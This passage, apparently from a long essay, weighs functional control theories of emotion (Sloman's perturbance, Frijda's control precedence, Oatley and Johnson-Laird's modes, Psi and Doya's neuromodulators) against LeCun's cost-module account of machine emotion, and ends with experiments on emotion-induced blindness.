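An evaluative theorist has a good reply to some of this. If insistence is a rough estimate of importance and urgency, then it is an evaluation, and a designer could add a second score to LeCun's agent. But that score would be insistence only if it also determined what got the agent's attention, so the designer would also have to add a filter or something like one.

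### Primary, secondary and tertiary emotions

Sloman used the layers to distinguish three kinds of emotion, according to which parts of the architecture they involve:

- Primary emotions involve the reactive layer and its alarms. A man who jumps back from a stick because it looks like a snake has a primary emotion.
- Secondary emotions begin in deliberation. Someone is about to forward an email to a customer when she realises that the customer would see her colleagues' rude remarks further down, and she goes cold.
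- Tertiary emotions involve the self-monitoring layer, which loses some of its control over deliberation. A man who has been through a humiliating meeting tries to get back to work, but keeps rehearsing what he should have said.

LeCun's two sources of emotion partly match Sloman's primary and secondary emotions. The intrinsic cost responds to the current state, as the reactive layer does, and the critic predicts trouble, as deliberation does when it triggers a secondary emotion. But in Sloman's account, detecting trouble isn't enough for either kind of emotion, because the alarm must also affect the rest of the system. LeCun's account has nothing like tertiary emotions, unless the configurator could try and fail to keep the agent's planning on one subject.

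Tertiary emotions are the most distinctive part of the theory and have gone by several names. Sloman and Croucher called them emotions. Beaudoin proposed "perturbance" in his thesis because he thought researchers were wasting time arguing over what "emotion" ought to mean. Sloman later switched to "tertiary emotion", and the 2020 paper went back to "perturbance" and replaced "primary emotion" with "alarm".

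A perturbance is a state in which motives tend to disrupt or otherwise influence deliberation, even if the agent tries to prevent it. So an agent without self-monitoring could be very distractible, but it would have no control over its attention to lose. The word "tend" helps answer the objection that grief doesn't interrupt people all the time. A man who cooks dinner without thinking of his late wife is still grieving, because his motives concerning her are insistent and would interrupt him if the cooking took less of his attention.

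Perturbance can also occur without an interruption. Beaudoin and his co-authors suppose that a motive can use up some of an agent's capacity for deliberation while the agent pursues another goal. The widower might follow the recipe correctly but more slowly, or think about it more concretely.

### Grief, infatuation and what perturbance leaves out

The 1996 paper treats grief as a long process of mental reorganisation. Attachment to someone creates many mechanisms that generate motives concerning that person, such as wanting to tell them things, listen for their key in the door and plan weekends around them. After the person dies, these mechanisms keep producing motives that are highly insistent and impossible to satisfy. Mourning takes a long time partly because the mind has to take these mechanisms apart, which involves thinking about the person a great deal.

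Beaudoin and his co-authors add the opposite case, limerence, the technical name for the attraction phase of romantic love, when the mind is building an attachment. They quote a diary in which someone complains that every thought returns to the person they love, however hard they try to think about something else. Grief and limerence can both last for weeks or months, and the paper contrasts them with the short episodes that many psychologists have in mind when they define emotion.

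Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996), in *Commentary on "Towards a design-based analysis of emotional episodes"*, criticised the notions of perturbance and self-control in this account of grief. They also objected that it reduces the role of grief to a need for cognitive reorganisation and neglects grief's other possible affective and motivational functions.

The philosopher Dan Lloyd gives an example in his *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"* that raises a different difficulty. He was thinking about the paper while watching his one-year-old daughter open and close a cabinet door. It struck him how terrible it would be to lose someone he loved, and a pang of love for her stopped his work on the paper. He calls such feelings perturbances, but a single interruption like this fits Simon's theory just as well. To tell whether it was a perturbance in the strict sense,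 we would need to know whether he could have gone back to the paper if he had tried.

A further problem with using perturbance as a theory of emotion is that grief, limerence and an earworm can all involve the same loss of control over attention. The difference between grief and limerence depends largely on what the motives are about and on whether the agent takes the situation to be good or bad. Wright and his co-authors describe the perturbant states in grief as "negatively valenced", and the 2020 paper includes positive or negative evaluation in its definition of a motivator. So this functional control theory already needs evaluation, which something like a cost module could supply.

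The evidence for the theory is fairly thin. The case study of grief illustrates the theory with quotations from bereaved people but doesn't test it against rivals. In *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, Wright and his co-authors say they don't claim that their architecture is part of the causal structure of the human mind, and call it an early stage in a search for a better one. The 2020 paper draws on research about worry, rumination and insomnia, but mostly to reinterpret existing findings.

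It does include one idea that researchers could test fairly directly. Beaudoin thinks that perturbance delays sleep, and he devised a technique, serial diverse imagining, in which a person trying to sleep deliberately pictures a series of unrelated scenes. This is supposed to work partly by interfering with whatever motives are keeping the person awake. The authors leave open whether thorough experiments will show that the technique works. Even if they do, this would be only weak support for the architecture, since many theories predict that distraction helps worried people sleep.

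### Affect without emotion

In the 2003 chapter, Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz also distinguish belief-like from desire-like states in simpler agents by their functions. The function of a desire-like state is to get the agent to change something or keep it as it is. The function of a belief-like state is to provide information that helps desire-like states do this. In a thermostat, the temperature reading is belief-like and the dial setting is desire-like. Neither state has to be as sophisticated as a human belief or desire.

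Desire-like states include preferences, pains and pleasures, and make up most of what the chapter means by affect. Attitudes are another kind of affect in Sloman's theory. *Start Your EM(otion En)gine* (2023), a survey of work on emotion for video game characters, describes attitudes as collections of beliefs, motivations and mechanisms that concern one thing. For example, a woman's love for her sister is an attitude that can last forty years, even if she has emotions about her sister only now and then.

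By this standard LeCun's agent has affective states. The world model is belief-like, since its job is to predict correctly. The intrinsic cost is desire-like, since its job is to get the agent to avoid some states and seek others. The critic is belief-like in training, because the agent corrects it when predicted and actual discomfort differ, and desire-like in planning, because the actor steers away from states the critic scores badly. LeCun uses the critic to explain fear, but a forecast of discomfort can be accurate and affect the choice of plan without being an emotion in the chapter's sense.

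The chapter gives a generic definition of emotion, in its section 6.1, which is meant to cover simple organisms as well as people. An organism is in an emotional state if some part of it, whose function is to detect and respond to abnormal states, has detected something and meets one of two conditions:

1. It is interrupting, preventing, disturbing or modulating processes that other parts of the organism began in response to other states.
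2. It is disposed to do so, but a filter or a priority mechanism is currently holding it back.

This definition improves on Simon's two requirements because it excludes the tick of a processor's clock, which is regular and detects nothing abnormal. It is still broad, though. If one reads "function" loosely enough to cover machines, a laptop that slows its processor because it is overheating qualifies as a case of modulation.

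At first sight, a cost module seems to make an agent affective without making it emotional, which is the middle position mentioned earlier. It scores every state the agent perceives or imagines, whether dangerous or routine, and the actor uses the scores to choose among plans in the ordinary way.

However, some of LeCun's intrinsic cost terms come close to the definition. A term for force overloads might stay at zero until a joint is in danger, much like a detector of abnormal states. When it rises, the actor produces a different plan, and a defender of LeCun can call that modulation. Excluding it requires saying that choosing a plan based on a score is different from disturbing a process already under way. This distinction seems right for a robot planning its next move, but it is harder to maintain for one that replans several times a second and changes course halfway across a room.

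### Does emotion need its own mechanism?

Sloman warns that a machine may not need a dedicated module to have emotions, because emotions can emerge when mechanisms that exist for other reasons interact. In an online post from around 1990, he wrote that intelligent agents with limited resources and many changing motives need mechanisms that "INCIDENTALLY" can generate emotional states. He added that feeling those emotions requires further self-monitoring mechanisms.

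Sloman and Croucher compared this to thrashing in a computer's operating system. When a computer has too many tasks for its memory, it can spend most of its time moving data back and forth and very little on the tasks. Thrashing is an unintended result of a design that works well under a lighter load, and there is no thrashing module to remove. On their view, perturbance arises similarly from motive generators, filters and limited deliberation, each of which is useful. *Perturbance*, a 2017 talk by Beaudoin, Hyniewska and Hudlicka, lists parsimony among this explanation's attractions.

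Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002), in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, an IBM research report, dispute this. They argue that a mind needs an emotion mechanism to produce control states. In their account, the mechanism coordinates activity across the layers, responds flexibly to new situations, gives meaning to experience, and acquires and acts on learned goals. Without a general mechanism, they say, a designer would have to specify a control state and a response for every possible conflict between processes, and no designer could foresee them all.

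Their argument about the designer's burden seems to fail. If perturbance emerges from a filter and a shortage of deliberation, the designer doesn't have to list the conflicts in advance. Similarly, the designer of an operating system doesn't have to list the combinations of programs that could make it thrash.

They also read Sloman as claiming that emotion, as a by-product, has no direct causal role in thought or behaviour. This doesn't follow, because by-products can have effects. Thrashing slows a computer down, and a perturbance by definition affects deliberation. Beaudoin and his co-authors say explicitly that perturbance has no function but matters a great deal for how well the agent copes. Alvarado and her co-authors cite experiments in which changing people's emotions changed their memory, perception and attention. These experiments show that emotion influences thought, which Sloman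 can accept.

Their best evidence concerns positive emotion. They cite the psychologist Alice Isen, who found that positive affect helps people solve problems and learn, and point out that alarms and conflicts over resources don't explain this well. Sloman's theory shares this weakness with Simon's, which had trouble with contentment. Perhaps a general mechanism that widens attention when things are going well would explain Isen's finding better.

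The disagreement is also smaller than it seems, because H-CogAff has the kind of dedicated machinery that Alvarado and colleagues want. Its alarm system detects trouble and changes how everything else works. The 2003 chapter accepts that the mechanisms behind emotions interrupt and modulate other processes, so for startle and sudden fright the two sides mostly differ over whether to call the mechanism or the resulting state the emotion. They differ more seriously over grief and infatuation. Sloman thinks these need no machinery beyond what motives and deliberation already require, whereas Alvarado and colleagues think an emotion system is at work in all thought, even thought that seems unemotional.

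They propose building emotion mainly from two mechanisms. Valence gives a state a positive or negative value, and arousal determines how strong and widespread the effects are. Attention narrows as arousal increases. LeCun's cost module supplies something close to valence, but he describes no counterpart to arousal. So even if they are right and Sloman is wrong about whether emotion needs its own mechanism, a cost module would provide only about half of what an agent needs.

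The other warning is that intelligence doesn't require emotions, only mechanisms that may produce them. Alvarado and her co-authors quote Sloman as writing in 1999 that "mechanisms required for intelligence sometimes produce emotions". This view conflicts with the claim The Decoder attributes to LeCun, that future AI systems will need emotions, but not with his 2022 claim.

Some of Sloman's admirers have understood him differently. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in her commentary on the 1996 paper, praised its message that emotions, "as controlling and scheduling mechanisms", are essential to any complex intelligent system. Beaudoin quotes her approvingly in *More about the significance of mental perturbance*, an undated post on his newsletter, luccogzest. He describes perturbance there as an emergent consequence of certain architectures, not an optional feature of mind. The two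 positions are compatible if Boden means the mechanisms that schedule motives and Sloman means the disturbances they sometimes produce. But a mind capable of perturbance need not often be in that state, and someone who manages her attention well may rarely be.

LeCun's agent has a single world model engine, so it meets one of the conditions from which Sloman and Croucher started. By their reasoning, it would begin to have emotions if new motives arose independently of its planning and could take over that engine. The cost module would matter mainly as a source of those motives. A machine with the same cost module but enough engines to consider every motive at once would have much less need to filter them, and might hardly ever be in a state that Sloman would call a tertiary emotion.

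## Readiness to act and changes of mode across the whole system

Simon and Sloman were mostly interested in what an emotion does to thinking that is already under way. Frijda began with what an emotion gets a person ready to do. Someone angry with a neighbour may shout at him, complain to the council or refuse to greet him for a year. These behaviours have little in common, but each is a way of hurting the neighbour or making him stop. In *The Emotions* (1986), Frijda argued that such a shared aim characterises an emotion like anger.

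### Action readiness and control precedence

Frijda uses the term "action readiness" for being prepared, or unprepared, to deal with the world in a certain way. He defines each kind of readiness by its aim. In fear, the aim is typically to get out of reach of something, and in disgust it is typically to get rid of an object. Frijda also includes a disinclination to deal with anything at all, as in apathy.

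Frijda, Ridderinkhof and Rietveld (2014), in *Impulsive action*, describe readiness as a set of preparations too weak to produce movement. Attention turns to the target, the brain's motor areas become more excitable, and relevant skills become easier to call on. The only visible sign may be a slight backward tilt of the head, and sometimes there is only a recurring thought.

According to Frijda and his co-authors, a person first appraises an event as good or bad for something he cares about. The appraisal makes him ready to change his relation to the event, and this readiness then selects an action that serves its aim from those his abilities and surroundings allow. A hostile man in a street riot who sees a bicycle may throw it at a police van. He doesn't need a plan, because the van is in front of him. One event can also produce several kinds of readiness at once, which they think helps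 people control themselves. An employee whose manager insults him may be ready to hit back but also ready to protect his job, so he keeps quiet.

Readiness to act often involves no emotion, as when a typist's fingers are ready for the next key. Frijda argued that emotional readiness also has control precedence, a tendency to override other goals and persist against interference. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino, in *The Motivational Theory of Emotions* (2014), quotes a 1986 passage in which Frijda writes that action tendencies "clamor for attention and for execution". They wait for an opportunity, persist through interruptions, interrupt other activities and take over much of the mind's capacity for handling information. In *The Laws of Emotion* (1988), Frijda turned part of this into a general "law of closure", which states that emotions tend to be closed to the demands of goals other than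 their own.

This explains why people go on reproaching someone who has already apologised. Some evidence also links control precedence to how strong an emotion feels. Frijda and colleagues cite a finding that when people rated features like these for a past emotional incident, the sum of the ratings correlated with how intense they said the emotion had been.

Interruption, the centre of Simon's theory, is only one part of control precedence. Frijda's theory also distinguishes fear from anger, which can interrupt a person equally well but prepare the person for different actions.

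### How far readiness tells emotions apart

If Frijda is right, we should be able to tell which emotion someone has from what they are ready to do. In an early test, Frijda asked people to rate remembered or imagined experiences of 30 emotions on 16 modes of action readiness, and they largely agreed about which modes went with which emotions. *Emotion categorization (N.Frijda)*, a slide from the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI), lists some of Frijda's pairings, including approach with desire, submitting with humility and inactivity with contentment. Interrupting is one mode among the others on the list, paired with surprise.

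Frijda, Kuipers and ter Schure (1989), in *Relations among emotion, appraisal, and emotional action readiness*, ran two studies in which people recalled times when they had been in each of 32 emotional states. For each memory, participants completed a questionnaire on how they had appraised the situation and what they had felt ready to do. Both kinds of answer distinguished the emotions. Their contributions were partly independent and additive, so knowing someone's readiness helped to identify the emotion even when the appraisal was already known. Appraisals also significantly predicted readiness.

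The finding that readiness adds information beyond appraisal is weak evidence against the evaluative theorist's view that emotions are nothing but appraisals and readiness simply follows from them. Questionnaires measure appraisal imperfectly, so even if a person's appraisal completely determined her readiness, her answers about readiness would still add information that her answers about appraisal had missed.

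*Emotion is for doing*, a later paper by Fontaine and Scherer, gives a clearer figure for readiness alone. They used a questionnaire about what emotion words imply, which included 16 action tendencies based on Frijda's theory. They reduced the tendencies to three underlying factors and used these to classify 46.1 per cent of the emotion terms correctly in 34 samples. The questionnaire has 24 emotion terms, so guessing would be right about 4 per cent of the time. Readiness therefore helps a lot in identifying an emotion, although classification by readiness alone gets more than half of the terms wrong.

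The factors are also relevant to LeCun's claim. The strongest one runs from defensive to appetitive tendencies and is closely related to whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant, which a cost module can supply. The other two run from disengaging to intervening and from submitting to attacking, and both are related to power. Two states can have the same energy in LeCun's sense even though the agent should attack in one and submit in the other. His planner can still find the right action for each, but the energy alone doesn't show which action that is.

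All these studies share the weakness of asking people about memories and words. Someone who can't remember whether she wanted to run away last spring may infer it from having called the episode fear. Fontaine and Scherer's own conclusion is about the meaning of emotion terms, and wanting to run away could be part of what "fear" means without being what causes fearful behaviour.

Frijda also accepted, in a passage quoted by OFAI, that emotions defined primarily by their object "cannot be specified by action tendency". Jealousy is a likely example. A jealous man may cling to his partner, spy on her, attack a rival or withdraw, and all of this is jealousy because he thinks a rival threatens the relationship. An evaluative theory seems to explain emotions like this better.

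### Two men and a tiger

In arguing for a motivational theory, Scarantino tries to show that evaluation is not enough even for fear. Regular Matt works in a bank. Twin Matt is a marine trained not to become afraid in danger, but is otherwise like him in all relevant respects. They are visiting a circus after hours when a tiger escapes. Both believe that the tiger is dangerous, want to avoid danger, and decide to run.

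Regular Matt trembles and sweats. He forgets the exit he has just come through, mistakes a shadow for a second tiger and tramples a small child. When he reaches a distant exit and finds it closed, he remembers a documentary that recommended standing still. He can't make himself do it, and climbs a small tree well within the tiger's reach. Twin Matt remembers where the nearest exit is and picks up the child on the way. When he finds the exit closed, he remembers the same documentary and stands still.

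The two men have the same beliefs and desires, so Scarantino concludes that these can't be enough to make an action emotional. An opponent might say that Regular Matt's desire for safety is stronger. Scarantino replies that a desire's strength depends on which other desires it overrides, and both men abandon everything else to reach the exit.

A better objection is that the men's evaluations differ after all. Twin Matt probably thinks he can cope with a tiger, and appraisal psychologists, including Frijda, usually count the ability to cope among the things a person appraises. Scarantino could stipulate that the men agree about this too, but then it is less obvious that only one of them would panic, and the example was supposed to make that obvious.

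Scarantino thinks that Regular Matt's tendency to avoid the tiger has control precedence, and that Twin Matt is simply reasoning about what to do. He divides control precedence into "precedence", which covers interruption, persistence and restricted access to information, and "preparation", which covers how the body gets ready. Both come in degrees, so a speaker nervous about a potentially hostile audience has less of each than a man facing a charging tiger. In some cases there may be no fact about whether a state is an emotion.

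The tendency sets only a general aim, such as safety. The person then uses ordinary reasoning to check whether pursuing the aim is compatible with their other goals, and to look for a way to achieve it. Suppose a woman's boss insults her in a meeting. She may slap him, decide to write a letter of complaint the next day, or conclude that her career matters more and let the anger die away. Scarantino counts the letter as an emotional action only if it serves the aim of her anger, she formed the intention while she was angry, and some of the anger remains when she writes it (she might still be imagining the slap).

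Scarantino doesn't count an action as emotional if someone takes it because they expect an emotion. Someone who takes a beta blocker before a speech to avoid being afraid is using a forecast in ordinary practical reasoning. LeCun's agent does something similar when it uses the critic, so by his standard it would not yet be afraid.

Scarantino's full definition says that an emotion is a system for prioritising actions that has the function of achieving a certain aim in a certain kind of situation. Fear, for example, has the function of achieving safety when there is danger, because its past successes in doing so explain why it exists. Scarantino allows for cultural as well as natural selection, and a defender of machine emotions could probably argue that training is also a kind of selection.

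The theory is less convincing about joy and sadness. Frijda thought that joy had no specific aim and that sadness was a "null state". Scarantino gives each a very general aim, "relating as such" for joy and "not relating as such" for sadness. But a sad man may stay in bed without aiming to stay there. It is hard to see how having the aim of not dealing with the world would differ from having lost interest in it.

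### Does control precedence answer Hyvärinen?

Hyvärinen, who sides with Simon, objects that a theory of action readiness is far too broad. Any simple neural network that learns by reinforcement (from rewards and penalties) can trigger action readiness, so it is hard to see what would be special about emotions if they were only action readiness. Frijda in effect accepted the premise, writing in a posthumous paper that preparation for movement occurs in all animals and that the importance of action readiness "goes far beyond emotions".

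Control precedence excludes a simple learner such as a program that has learned to play a game in which it moves a bat up or down to hit a ball. Just before the program moves, its network favours one direction, which is a sort of readiness. But the program has only one thing to do, so there is nothing for the readiness to interrupt. The program chooses again on every frame, so it doesn't persist in anything. It also uses the whole screen every time, so being ready to move up doesn't make it overlook anything.

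Some of these features are easy to add to the program. A small bonus for continuing the current action would make it persist, and a filter could hide the top of the screen whenever the program was moving down. Hardly anyone would say that these changes had given it an emotion. Control precedence is a plausible mark of emotion only in an agent with several goals and limited attention, where giving priority to one thing means giving up something else. Simon and Sloman started from the same conditions.

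So Frijda can answer the objection, but only by using control precedence, instead of readiness, to explain why a state is an emotion at all. Readiness then explains which emotion it is. This is fairly close to Hyvärinen's own view, although control precedence requires persistence and narrowed attention as well as interruption.

Strong hunger also has control precedence, since a starving man's readiness to eat overrides most other goals, and Evans found no principled way to exclude hunger from Simon's theory. In *Motivational Theories of Emotions in Philosophy and Affective Science*, Scarantino describes a 1969 proposal by the psychologist Dalbir Bindra, who treated fear and hunger as states of the same kind. Scarantino suggests that one might separate them by what usually triggers them, since hunger mostly begins inside the body and fear outside it, but he thinks the choice between the two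 classifications depends on which turns out to be more useful.

### Signals that put the whole system into a mode

Frijda's preparations affect attention, memory and the body together. In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) propose a theory of communication to explain how so many parts of a mind change at once. They take the mind to consist of many processors that work largely independently, each with its own goal, under a top-level processor that resembles a computer's operating system. These processors can communicate in two ways.

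Propositional signals have an internal structure that carries meaning, as a sentence does, and can convey a result or call up a particular procedure. Emotion signals have no such structure and don't stand for anything. They work more like hormones, spreading through the whole system, switching some processors on and others off, and holding the system in one of a few modes.

The crude signal is fast because the top-level processor doesn't have to interpret a message and work out what each part should do. It also needs fewer channels. Ten processors that each sent separate instructions to all the others would need 90 one-way channels, whereas one signal can reach all ten. But the signal has no content, so it gives the processors no information about the situation. A person may therefore feel low before knowing why. Oatley and Johnson-Laird think that adults usually also evaluate the situation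 consciously, and that this evaluation gives the mode a meaning.

The signals occur at what they call junctures, which are typically points in a plan where the evaluation of its likely success changes. They propose five basic emotions:

| Emotion | Juncture | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | The agent is achieving its subgoals | Continue with the plan, changing it where necessary |
| Sadness | A major plan fails, or the agent loses an active goal | Do nothing, or search for a new plan |
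| Anxiety | Something threatens the goal of self-preservation | Stop, watch the surroundings closely, perhaps escape |
| Anger | Something frustrates an active plan | Try harder, perhaps attack |
| Disgust | Something violates a goal concerned with taste | Reject the substance, perhaps withdraw |

Each mode makes a small range of goals and actions available, so an anxious animal can freeze or flee. Oatley and Johnson-Laird contrast this with an insect, in which a particular cue triggers a fixed pattern of behaviour. The modes also tend to inhibit one another. On their theory, the intensity of an emotion is the extent to which the system is locked into one mode, so a very bad score wouldn't amount to an intense emotion unless it affected a large part of the agent.

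Simon had difficulty explaining happiness, and this theory explains it better. In the happy mode, the agent treats mistakes as local problems. An experienced programmer who finds a bug usually knows what sort of repair it needs and can go on enjoying the work. A novice whose computer is only waiting for input may not know what has gone wrong, whether she is being stupid, or whether pressing a key will make things worse. Her problem is no longer local, and she moves into anxiety, anger or hopelessness.

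LeCun's agent could detect such junctures, since a sudden rise in the total cost of its best plan is a change in the plan's prospects. But it would still need the signal that changes the mode of the whole system.

Oatley and Johnson-Laird proposed their theory of modes without an experiment to test it. Their list of five relied mainly on evidence that people in different cultures recognise the same facial expressions, and they said that the number might change. Scarantino now thinks there is strong evidence that expressions and bodily changes vary a great deal within each emotion. This weakens the case for exactly these five, but it doesn't refute the theory, since a mode allows several responses.

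### Programmes in charge, and synchrony without one

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, reached a similar view by reasoning from evolution in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions* (2000). They believe the mind contains many specialised programmes for tasks such as recognising faces, choosing food, regulating sleep and avoiding predators. Programmes that work well separately can interfere with each other. For example, a tired person needs to stay awake if a lion is outside the tent. Cosmides and Tooby argue that natural selection therefore produced superordinate programmes, which activate some of the others, switch some off and adjust the rest. They think the emotions are these superordinate programmes.

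Their main example is someone who is alone at night and begins to suspect that something is stalking them. Many things change together:

- Faint rustling that the person would usually ignore becomes noticeable.
- Hunger, thirst and minor pains fade, and safety takes priority.
- New questions become urgent, such as where the baby is.
- The person sees the surroundings in terms of exposed and sheltered places, and remembers where there is somewhere to hide.
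- The heart speeds up for running, or slows down if the person freezes.

The list is a persuasive account of which changes would help, and many of them are familiar to anyone who has walked home nervously, but it doesn't show that one programme produces them all. Cosmides and Tooby expect to find such a programme for each type of situation that recurred often enough in our evolutionary past and had a large enough effect on reproduction. Constructionist psychologists reject this. They think that emotions come from general abilities, such as sorting experiences into categories, and that the responses within any one emotion vary too much to have a single cause. Scarantino replies that most motivational theories predict variation, because a system that sets an aim will use different means in different circumstances. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test unless one can say in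 advance which responses would serve the aim.

The psychologist Klaus Scherer's component process model does without a programme in charge. It defines an emotion as an episode in which the subsystems for appraisal, bodily regulation, action tendencies, expression and feeling, which usually run fairly independently, change in step. Normally, a person can digest lunch, smile at a colleague and think about a spreadsheet with little connection between the three. When the person appraises something as important to their concerns, the subsystems synchronise, and the emotion lasts until the synchrony ends.

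In Scherer's model, an emotion requires both an appraisal and the other changes it drives. In Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory of modes, the subsystems change in response to a signal, whereas in Scherer's model they can become coordinated by responding to the same appraisals and to each other. Scientists may be able to tell which happens by recording from many parts of the brain and body at once, if the recordings capture timing precisely enough.

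### Modes as settings that one can build

To build a mode, a programmer would need to know which settings to change and what each one does. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory specifies this in some detail. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach developed the theory further in *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence* (2009) and implemented it in a software architecture called MicroPsi.

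A Psi agent has needs, such as energy, safety, certainty, competence and the company of others. It has no emotion module. An emotion is a pattern in how the agent processes information, and it comes largely from the settings of a few modulators:

- Arousal is how strongly the agent is geared towards acting quickly. It rises when needs are strong and urgent.
- Resolution is how thoroughly the agent perceives and plans. It falls as arousal rises.
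- The selection threshold is how hard it is for another motive to replace the current one.
- The securing rate is how often the agent checks its surroundings for changes.

Resolution has a large effect on planning. An agent that considers five options at each of six steps has 5⁶, or 15,625, possible plans to examine, while one that considers three options at each of three steps has 27. The second agent can act almost immediately, but it will miss any danger that appears at the fourth step. Regular Matt's decision to climb a small tree looks like the result of planning at low resolution.

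In a simplified form, the selection threshold S means that an agent pursuing motive c switches to motive m only when

$$p(m) > p(c) + S$$

where p is the strength of a motive. Suppose a robot is mopping a floor with a motive of strength 0.5, and its motive to recharge reaches 0.6. With S at 0.05 it leaves for the charger, but with S at 0.3 it goes on mopping until the motive to recharge passes 0.8. With S at zero, an agent with two needs of similar strength might keep switching between them. The persistence in Frijda's control precedence is, in part, a high value of S.

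In this theory, anger is roughly a state in which something blocks the agent's goal, arousal and the selection threshold are high, and resolution is low. An angry agent acts fast, doesn't think about side effects and is hard to distract. In anxiety, the securing rate rises, so the agent keeps stopping to check its surroundings.

The settings don't fully determine the emotion. Someone wildly excited about winning a race may have high arousal, low resolution and little interest in anything else, just like someone who is furious. To tell them apart, Bach also has to include whether things are going well or badly and what the state is about. Evaluation also affects the settings themselves, because unmet needs raise arousal. A score like LeCun's "discomfort" could provide this evaluation, but he left open whether his configurator could change the settings.

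The computational neuroscientist Kenji Doya made a comparable proposal about the brain in *Metalearning and Neuromodulation* (2002). Neuromodulators are chemicals that a few small groups of neurons release over large areas of the brain, so they are natural candidates for global signals. Doya connected them with the quantities in a standard reinforcement learner:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\delta, \qquad P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}}$$

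V(s) is the reward the learner expects from state s onwards. After the learner receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′, the prediction error δ measures how much better things went than expected. The learning rate α determines how much δ changes the learner's expectation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, and β determines how consistently the learner picks the action with the highest value. The learner explores more when β is low.

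Doya proposed that dopamine signals δ, acetylcholine controls α, serotonin controls γ and noradrenaline controls β. Changing these settings can change behaviour a great deal even if the rewards stay the same. Suppose a project costs one unit of effort at each of four steps and then yields six units of reward. Its value at the start is

$$-(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3) + 6\gamma^4$$

When γ is 0.9, this comes to about 0.5, so the project is worth more than doing nothing, which has a value of 0. When γ is 0.7, it comes to about −1.1, and the best policy is to do nothing. The agent has stopped trying, even though the reward is just as large and the steps are no harder. β also affects the choice. With γ at 0.9, the agent chooses the project 62 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 99 per cent if β is 10.

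Doya's paper is about learning and decision-making, and none of his settings is an emotion. The brain is also unlikely to work this simply, because each of these chemicals acts on several types of receptor and has different effects in different regions. But his proposal shows how a few global signals could change a person's outlook without changing what she finds good or bad.

Coordinated settings are not enough for emotion, though. When a phone goes into battery-saving mode, it dims its screen, slows its processor and stops fetching email, all in response to a single need. A functional control theorist can accept this as a very limited counterpart of fatigue, or can require more, such as Frijda's persistence against competing goals, which the phone can't show because it has no goals of its own.

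### Interrupting and reconfiguring

An interruption changes what an agent is doing, while a reconfiguration changes how it does any task, including how widely it attends, how far ahead it plans and how easily it gets distracted. The two often happen together.

A brief startle is an interruption with almost no reconfiguration. A woman is adding up a column of figures when a window bangs in the wind. She jumps, looks round at the window and goes back to her figures. Her heart may beat faster for a few seconds, but she soon adds as quickly and carefully as before, and she is no more inclined to check the doors. Whether this is an emotion depends on the theory. Scarantino counts recoiling from a looming object as emotional because it has the same aim as fear, whereas Frijda thought reflexes were emotional only in a loose sense, if at all. Oatley and Johnson-Laird think surprise can lead into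 any of the basic emotions but is not one itself.

A slow shift into gloom can be a reconfiguration without an interruption. A shopkeeper's takings fall slightly every month after a supermarket opens nearby, and over the winter he becomes gloomy. He orders less stock, expects new ideas to fail, remembers the bad years more easily than the good ones and takes a long time over simple decisions. Yet the gloom never interrupts what he is doing. He finishes his accounts every evening, and his main goal is still to keep the shop open. Simon's theory explains little of this, but he could be described as having low arousal in the Psi theory, or a low discount factor in Doya's equations.

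Interrupts and changes of mode can affect each other. The gloomy shopkeeper may brood all evening over a complaint he would once have forgotten in a minute, because his new mode makes it easier for bad news to interrupt him.

Fear of an intruder usually requires both an interruption and a lasting change of mode. In an example from Oatley and Johnson-Laird, someone watching television alone in an empty house hears a door open. The fright interrupts her, and she then stays watchful for some time. An agent that could only be interrupted might look up at the noise and go straight back to the television. One that could only change its settings slowly would still be watching television when the intruder came in.

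## What experiments on people and animals show

Simon, Sloman and Frijda relied heavily on everyday examples, but the objection to LeCun has a strong first premise, that every emotion must interrupt, capture attention, shift priorities or reconfigure the system. Experiments can show fairly easily that emotions often have these effects, but it is much harder to show that a state without them couldn't be an emotion. Researchers would have to remove the effects without changing how the person evaluates the situation, then find out whether she was still afraid. Most researchers run simpler experiments, in which they show people something disturbing or hurt them slightly, and measure what happens to their attention or their brains.

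### Pictures that hide what comes next

An unpleasant picture can make people more likely to misjudge another picture shown shortly after it. Steven Most and colleagues found this effect in 2005 and named it emotion-induced blindness. *Don't look now! Emotion-induced blindness* (Goodhew and Edwards, 2022) describes the experiment. Viewers saw 17 photographs one after another in the same place, each for a tenth of a second. Nearly all showed landscapes or buildings, and viewers had to say whether the one lying on its side was turned to the left or the right. Shortly before this target came an irrelevant picture, which was either neutral or unpleasant, such as a scene of graphic violence. Viewers made more mistakes after an unpleasant picture than after a neutral one when it came two places before the target, but not when it came eight places before.

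Edwards, Denniston and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in emotion-induced blindness*, repeated this with 145 people and added pictures of medium intensity, such as animals about to attack. The strongest pictures included mutilated bodies and guns pointing at the camera. In a second experiment, the researchers showed 91 people only the distracting picture and the target, each followed by a meaningless pattern, to test whether the distracting pictures had stood out merely because they looked different from a long run of landscapes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would produce 50.

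| Picture before the target | With landscapes (145 people) | Without landscapes (91 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 77.8 | 88.8 |
| Medium intensity | 72.6 | 87.1 |
| High intensity | 66.6 | 82.7 |

The effect is larger than the difference in correct answers, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. If a viewer sees the target with probability q and otherwise guesses, the proportion of correct answers is q + (1 − q)/2. On this assumption, people in the first experiment saw the target about 56 per cent of the time after a neutral picture and about 33 per cent after a high-intensity one. In the second experiment, the strongest pictures had a smaller but still clear effect, while the effect of the medium ones didn't differ significantly from that of the neutral ones.

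Other researchers have shown that the emotional meaning of the pictures matters, not just their colours or shapes. In one experiment that Goodhew and Edwards describe, people learned to associate photographs of either birds or cars with a blast of white noise. Afterwards those photographs produced the blindness too, while photographs they had learned to associate with the sound of ocean waves did not.

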